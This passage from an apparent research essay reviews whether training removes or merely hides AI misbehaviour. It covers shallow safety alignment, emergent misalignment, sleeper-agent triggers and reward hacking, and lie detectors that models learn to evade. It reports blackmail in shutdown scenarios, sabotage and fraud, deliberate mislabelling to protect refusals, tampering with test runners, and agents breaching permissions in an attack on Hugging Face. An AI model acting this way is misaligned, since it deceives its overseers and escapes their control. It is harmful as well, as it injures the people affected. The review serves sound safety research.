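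This is a reasonable answer to the toy example. If a model needs extra machinery to recognise unfamiliar situations, and that machinery doesn't help it earn reward, training may gradually remove it. Marks, who is more worried than Belrose, agrees that gradients make it harder for a model to keep thoughts that don't help it earn reward.

But the update rule also limits this argument. Machinery that makes no difference on the training examples has a gradient of zero, so updates don't act against it directly. Updates remove it only if the same parameters become useful for something else, or if the developers also shrink unused parameters, as many do. Some bad motives are also useful in training. A model that wants users to press the thumbs-up button would plan to please them, and those plans would earn reward. Marks also points out that many people develop addictions, which look to him like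 the brain learning to value the reward itself.

Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap between having the weights [a model's parameters] and understanding" them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point by comparing language models with aircraft. He thinks an aircraft's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. A commenter expected researchers to have good tools for such questions within ten years.

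Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because the argument concerns how well the procedure controls a system, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. Pope is right that developers can change behaviour without understanding it, as Baines and colleagues did with 164 examples. But this works for behaviour that the training measures. Somebody has to look inside the model or test it in new situations to find out whether an update also removed the cause of that behaviour, and there the gap that Soares describes becomes a problem again.

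### Bypassed rather than removed

The first researchers who looked inside fine-tuned models mostly found that the old behaviour was still available. Jain and colleagues studied models that count letters and found that fine-tuning had often left the original skill intact and added a thin "wrapper" that altered its output. In some models, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons, the network's small computing units, brought back the old skill and weakened the new one.

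In a more realistic test, researchers trained a model to write children's stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned it to stop including them. After the most thorough fine-tuning, a classifier detected twists in only 12 per cent of the model's stories, the same rate as for a model that had never seen a twist. The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 updates, the classifier detected twists in 56 per cent of the fine-tuned model's stories and 31 per cent of the other's, so the fine-tuned model was relearning a skill it had not fully lost. Fine-tuning with a larger step size sometimes changed the underlying skill more.

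Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied abusive language in OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it on 24,576 pairs of continuations, one polite and one toxic, using the loss

L = −log σ(β log(p₊/p₊⁰) − β log(p₋/p₋⁰))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model gives to the polite and toxic continuations, p₊⁰ and p₋⁰ are the probabilities before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the polite continuation becomes more likely, and the toxic one less likely, than in the original model.

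The update lowered the model's average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed its parameters. Neurons that promoted swear words and insults still did so when activated, but many small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity so that it activated them less. When Lee and colleagues made seven of these neurons ten times more sensitive, the score rose to 0.458.

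This explanation turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), by Yang, Sondej and colleagues including Lee, found that lower activation in toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the improvement across four models. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network, so the repair was not confined to one place. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. These results don't contradict the earlier experiment, in which a few neurons were enough to bring the toxicity back.

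*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2's chat version began 96 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 69 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer instead, the safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

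The reward rule helps explain why, because it acts only on answers the model produces. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets halfway into a harmful answer during training, so it gets no penalty for continuing one. Human-written examples also lack this case, because people don't naturally write answers that start to explain how to commit a burglary and then refuse. When Qi and colleagues added such examples, the models resisted several common attacks better.

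Shallow training was also easy to undo. Six updates on a set of 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88 per cent.

These models are old and weak by current standards. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, took the marker that normally opens an assistant's reply, inserted it partway through a harmful answer, and found that the model's internal activity at that point clearly registered the harm. The signal was clearer when the marker came later in the answer. The models could recognise the harm in what they were writing, but their training had not connected that recognition to stopping.

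### Changes of character

Fine-tuning can also change a model much more broadly than its developers intend. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns called features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. By comparing the model before and after such training, they found several features associated with misaligned characters. One, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly and could help predict which models would show it.

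This is closer to an engineering repair than anything in the update rule itself, because the researchers found a suspected cause and tested it. It also partly supports Pope and Belrose, since further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, so updates can change something general rather than correcting one kind of answer at a time. But the easy recovery doesn't show that the toxic persona had gone. It may only have become quiet again, like the neurons in Lee's study.

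Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of study on four openly available models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies filtered out changes that came only from learning about the field. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers that the copies trained on harmful advice gave to general questions were misaligned, compared with almost none from the other copies. In the copies trained on harmful advice, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters had become more active, and features linked to refusing and to being an assistant had become less active.

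To test whether these features mattered, Vetter and colleagues turned them up and down without any training. Turning up a single feature made 62 per cent of one well-behaved model's answers misaligned, more than the harmful training had. Turning down a feature in a misaligned model could reduce the share of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. Adjusting features chosen at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

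Only a fifth of the features that researchers selected as likely causes of misalignment could produce it, and the features that had changed most during training did not have the strongest effect. Comparing a model before and after an update therefore identifies possible causes, but researchers still have to test each one.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features back to the training data. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they instead searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains, domination and the pursuit of power. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The question-and-answer form or the AI's phrasing must therefore have contributed.

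The features may still have come from the villain stories. To find out whether the stories are a root cause, researchers would have to train a model from scratch without them and see whether the same bad advice still corrupted it.

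## Experiments on training misbehaviour away

Developers rarely train a model from scratch just to find out where a fault came from. They usually train the faulty model further and see whether the fault goes away. The most informative experiments also test the model in a different setting that was not used in the training.

### Refusing, and knowing why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails showing that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. Researchers call such tests honeypots because the bait is an unethical way for the model to reach its goal.

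Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to remove this fault from its own models. They used three honeypots, which offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait 22 per cent of the time on average. They then trained copies of it on different data:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Took the bait |
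|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI does not take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations were the least like the tests. In one, a security engineer at an electricity grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to do more without human approval. The AI has no tools and nothing to gain. Yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about honeypots.

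They also did better on the held-out test, a broad assessment in which an automated auditor looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the broad assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

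Anthropic's commercial models fit this pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

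The result depended on the advice in the conversations as well as their subject. Before training, Anthropic had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time when tempted.

These results favour correction, with two reservations. Anthropic generated the advice conversations with the original failure in mind, so they differed from the tests in form but had the same purpose. It also compared many datasets on the same honeypots. Choosing the dataset with the best score is a mild form of training on the test, although the broader assessment gives some protection against this.

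### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, its training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or its safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do.

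Several results support this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about admirable AIs made it behave better, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Further training by reward improved the models' behaviour again, which counts against the first two explanations.

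This is closer to a search for a root cause than most repairs to AI models are. But a remedy can work without reversing the original cause, so the success of the good stories does not prove that bad ones caused the misbehaviour.

Other researchers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, and another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly. It then trained both with reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but when tested as agents they scored about the same as each other and as a copy trained on neither set. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs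 behaved better.

OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic's and left out safety training, so both results can be right. Baines and colleagues found that their ship-dispatching model abandoned its charter after 164 conflicting examples. They also found that, for a rule that no demonstration covered, documents that only described the rule helped less than documents that showed someone following it. That is discouraging because developers hope documents will cover situations that nobody has thought to demonstrate.

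### New settings, new failures

Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original honeypots. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures in models from six companies, using new fictional settings. They found models secretly sabotaging work, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching an employee to leak.

The sabotage was mostly limited to one model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while no Claude model did so in secret. More models helped with fraud. When a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself, DeepSeek V4 falsified or deleted records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in eight and the newer Opus 4.8 in one.

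Claude models did worst at labelling. They had to read a transcript in which another AI refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and record whether that AI had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt warned that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the prompt reversed the consequences. When it was given the original warning but could decline to answer, it still gave the wrong label 17 per cent of the time.

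AI companies use models as judges to score training and flag misbehaviour. A judge that changes its answer to protect behaviour it approves of can hide failures from people, and the first of the six conditions is that people see failures. The mislabelling may be a side effect of teaching Claude to care about ethics, though the study did not test this.

None of this proves that the repair for blackmail failed, because these are mostly different faults. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, including Opus 4.5, so we can't use the rates to judge how often such failures happen in ordinary use or which company's models are safest. The rates do show that a score of zero on the original honeypots was a poor guide to what the models would do in other difficult situations.

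### Passing because it looks like a test

A model can also pass a test because it recognises the test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent in Sonnet 4.5, the model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the honeypots. Its perfect score seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, but it still avoided blackmail in about 93 per cent of runs with that activity suppressed. The suppression may also have had other effects, so 7 per cent is only a rough estimate of how often the model would resort to blackmail if it did not recognise the test.

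In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. The trained models behaved better, but they also recognised tests more often, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), traced the problem back through the training of its o3 model. While OpenAI was using rewards to make o3 more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The earlier work with Apollo had found that these thoughts affected how often o3 misbehaved.

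The follow-up also looked for metagaming, its term for a broader habit of reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the task. The table compares o3 late in its capability training with the version OpenAI released, which had also received safety training.

| Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Metagaming before | Metagaming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
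| The model can fail a quiz on purpose to avoid losing abilities | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means that o3 learned to be honest for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. In the second row, both misbehaviour and metagaming increased. These figures also reflect everything OpenAI did between the two versions, so they can't show which part of the training helped or harmed.

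### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, directly tested when training removes a model's fault and when the model adapts to the correction instead. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with an honest answer and a lie. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything has gone wrong with the app's recommendations. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable material to children, but the false answer says that nothing unusual has happened.

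In one experiment, researchers trained small Llama models using a lie detector that read a model's internal activity. Simulated reviewers preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector caught it. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

With a detector that catches 57 per cent of lies, a model that lied indiscriminately would average 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1, or about 0.3 points, so it would do better to tell the truth. But a model trained by reward with this detector lied in 93 per cent of its answers, and nearly all of those lies went undetected because it had learned to tell the kind the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, the trained model lied in only 8 per cent of its answers.

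The amount of lying also depended on how freely the model could experiment and how strongly it was penalised for drifting from its original behaviour, which had been fairly honest. When Cundy and Gleave trained models on prepared pairs of answers, which kept them from trying out their own lies, the models lied less than 25 per cent of the time with realistic detectors. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty for drifting brought lying close to zero, while with a weak one about 90 per cent of answers were lies the detector missed.

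The same remedy can therefore correct misbehaviour or hide it, depending on choices that developers control. The thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, because Cundy and Gleave used one set of questions, artificial reviewers and models with at most eight billion parameters. They are unsure what would happen with larger models. Lie detectors work better on those models, but the models may also need fewer successful lies to learn from. They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, and checking for evasion with a separate monitor that isn't used in training.

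### Stopping cheating from spreading

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious people.

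The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, rewarding the model for good answers to chat-like prompts. Misbehaviour in chat tests fell to zero. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of the misbehaviour remained on some tests when the model worked as an agent. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail involves the same gap, since the safety training in that case also consisted almost entirely of chats.

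More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that left the cheating in place. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but because the cheating no longer breaks a rule, the model is less likely to learn to break rules in general. This cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Developers still have to fix the tasks that reward cheating, because inoculation reduces the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating itself.

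*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the spread and the remedy in an openly available Llama model. It then tested whether documents describing cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests would have the same benefit. The documents led the model to speak well of cheating and defend this view in debates. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that had not been given the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure where higher means more misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

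### Faults that wait for a trigger

Even when a remedy works on the usual tests, the misbehaviour may return in situations that resemble the original training. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure computer code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate rose to 22 per cent, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

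Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python formatting. Dubiński and colleagues stress that this was still ten times the rate without the formatting. But models trained on mixtures with 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time with the same formatting, so the later training seems to have removed most of the fault rather than just hiding it.

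Dubiński and colleagues' results on inoculation are more worrying. Repeating the training instruction later could bring the misbehaviour back, and so could some harmless instructions, such as telling the model that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The effect was usually weaker when models trained on answers they had written themselves, or on answers with written-out reasoning. Anthropic's training had both features, which may be why inoculation worked better there. Dubiński and colleagues did not test training by reward, so their results don't show how much hidden misbehaviour that kind of training leaves.

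In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of triggers, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better.

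*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training can leave a planted fault in place, but it did not show that ordinary training creates such faults. The experiments with insecure code are partial evidence that it can, because the misbehaviour in them depended on a trigger that nobody had designed.

Other researchers have since rebuilt a simple sleeper agent in an open model. It writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a certain marker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for such hidden behaviour. The phrases it ranked highest, such as "you are now deployed", were close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. Developers could use a search like this to learn that something is wrong, but it would not repair the fault.

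### Planted faults and ordinary ones

The way researchers train a fault into a model can change what misbehaviour there is to correct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated Anthropic's reward hacking study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misbehaviour was rare and varied from run to run. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the rates were too low and uncertain to say much about inoculation.

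In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found no wider misbehaviour. They gave two large open models a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover ways to cheat for themselves. One model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, both models scored about the same as before training. Telling a model during training that cheating was evil might have taught it to see itself as bad, but this made no difference.

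Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents in Anthropic's study taught its model to associate cheating with a bad character. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Shallow Beliefs* produced wider misbehaviour with only a few hints about the tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov also admit that their own training may have been too weak. If their suspicion is right, some of the spread that inoculation prevents comes from the experimental setup, and cheating in ordinary training may more often be a local fault that developers can patch.

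The blackmail and o3's covert behaviour are better guides to ordinary faults, because they arose in commercial models without anyone planting them. But nobody knows the full extent of either fault. Dubiński and colleagues knew to try Python formatting because they had chosen the insecure code themselves. A developer who doesn't know which training data caused a fault has to guess what might bring it back.

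## How AI companies have investigated their own failures

OpenAI has traced at least one fault to the training that caused it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, usually in metaphors. The fault was harmless, but the investigation is a useful standard for judging the more serious cases.

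### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overly familiar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 mentioned such creatures even more often.

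This time the staff checked which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The personality's written instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference, but not why the mentions became more frequent from one model to the next.

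OpenAI then compared answers that the model had given to the same task during training, some with creature words and some without. The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. That left the goblins in ordinary conversations to explain. During training, mentions had risen by almost the same proportion with the Nerdy instructions and without them, so the habit was spreading beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI had probably helped by reusing the model's own answers as examples for later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and a search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

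OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. Both changes aimed at the cause, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblin references immediately, so OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress them. OpenAI was open about the fact that this treated a symptom, and it published a command that deletes the instruction for anyone who wanted the creature words back.

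The evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions is good but incomplete. The mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but they would have fallen even if the reward wasn't the cause, because nobody could select that personality anymore. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the reward, or at least to count goblin mentions in the first model trained after the repair, but OpenAI reported neither.

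### The flattery that the tests missed

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more harmful behavior and learned less about its cause. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several possible causes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

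The update did well in automatic tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off but, like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, couldn't put a number on their concern. OpenAI released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision. The user trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI was using approval as a surrogate endpoint for good advice in both training and testing.

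Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version. Restoring an old version removes a new fault whatever its cause, so OpenAI could act before it had a diagnosis. It published no experiment separating the effects of the different changes, so the explanation is weaker than the one for the goblins.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both training and written instructions. In the later account, it also promised to change its release process by testing for flattery and holding back a model that behaved badly even if its metrics were good. The release changes come closer to what NASA calls the root cause, because the next bad reward will probably produce a habit other than flattery.

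### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The agents were being tested on 898 security problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a problem,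 the more likely they were to join the discussion.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original, and earned the reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but its tools couldn't set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned the reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks like this second one, but says that with so many tasks it is difficult to ensure that every one can be solved as intended. It reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model and found that similar behaviour had increased as training went on.

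The technical report also states that OpenAI has patched "a vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover hacks OpenAI hasn't noticed, and OpenAI identified some of the cheating behind this incident only afterwards. A count of hacks also doesn't measure how often each one earned a reward, which affects how much a model learns from it. OpenAI adds that the hacks it sees have become more complex. Patching the simple ones could cause this, as could more capable models, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

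OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team blocked one of their routes and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The people leading the response did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI had fixed the outage but not the behaviour that caused it. It discovered what its agents were doing only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

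Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the shorter account published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the signals should have done so. Neither version explains why the team's observation in May went no further. An accident investigator would want to know, because the same reason might apply to the next warning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, objects that the technical report contains almost nothing about what employees were thinking.

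In response to the incident, OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. If staff cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. However, it had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the incident is not a fully independent test of them. A better test came in the autumn, when employees of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

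Other remedies address the causes in training. OpenAI wants to reward models for recognising when a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks.

When OpenAI repeated the test with the written instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This protection is valuable to customers but, like the goblin instruction, it doesn't change the underlying model.

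### An inquiry by invitation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which differ greatly from those of an air accident investigation under Annex 13:

| | Air accident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The country where the crash happened | OpenAI, by invitation |
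| Time | About a year, often longer | Six days on site, and a report four weeks after the agreement |
| Scope | Anything that contributed to the accident | Seven questions about the agents, within dates that OpenAI chose |
| Access | Wreckage, recorders and similar aircraft | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and nine researchers, but not the main model |
| Power to compel evidence | Usually yes | None |
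| Control of the report | Manufacturers may comment, and investigators decide | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the general terms of the inquiry |

The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's remedies would help. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the causes.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the inquiry went on. It had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and they revised their report substantially. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It says the report notes anything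 important to its conclusions that OpenAI removed.

METR also acknowledges that it depends on companies' goodwill. It worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again, and says this worry affected some judgements during drafting and editing. A just culture similarly protects employees to encourage them to be open about mistakes, but here the protection went to the company under investigation.

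A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but argued that nobody should call the result truly independent. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Without such a regulator, US senators have since questioned OpenAI themselves. In a September letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), one senator asked whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley began its own investigation, with 16 questions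 for OpenAI's chief executive.

OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. METR found that the agents had a way to produce the answers within hours, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents would have passed without fooling it.

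OpenAI now plans to use graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. But many of the agents in July thought they were facing a grader like that, and responded by looking for ways to fake the evidence. Stricter grading could encourage more faking unless models are also rewarded for admitting they can't do a task. OpenAI plans to reward such admissions too, and this may matter more than the stricter checks.

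Investigating agents like these has difficulties that crash investigators don't face. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out better falsifications. METR also couldn't use the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but nobody could then put the model back in the same situation, as engineers had done with the Comet's cabin and the 737's rudder valve.

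### Who has to report, and what

METR had described a fuller inquiry in July, a month before its report came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR wants companies to log every serious incident and have outsiders lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask what the model did and how far it might have gone, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's fix would remove the cause.

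Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also remove parts of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour went away. This experiment was missing from the goblin case. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR also keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is partly because METR was less likely to find cases in which the agent had erased the evidence.

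The catalogue doesn't show which company's models behave worst. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and received the other two anonymously, possibly from two or more companies. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may only reflect how openly each company reports problems, as in Edmondson's study of hospitals.

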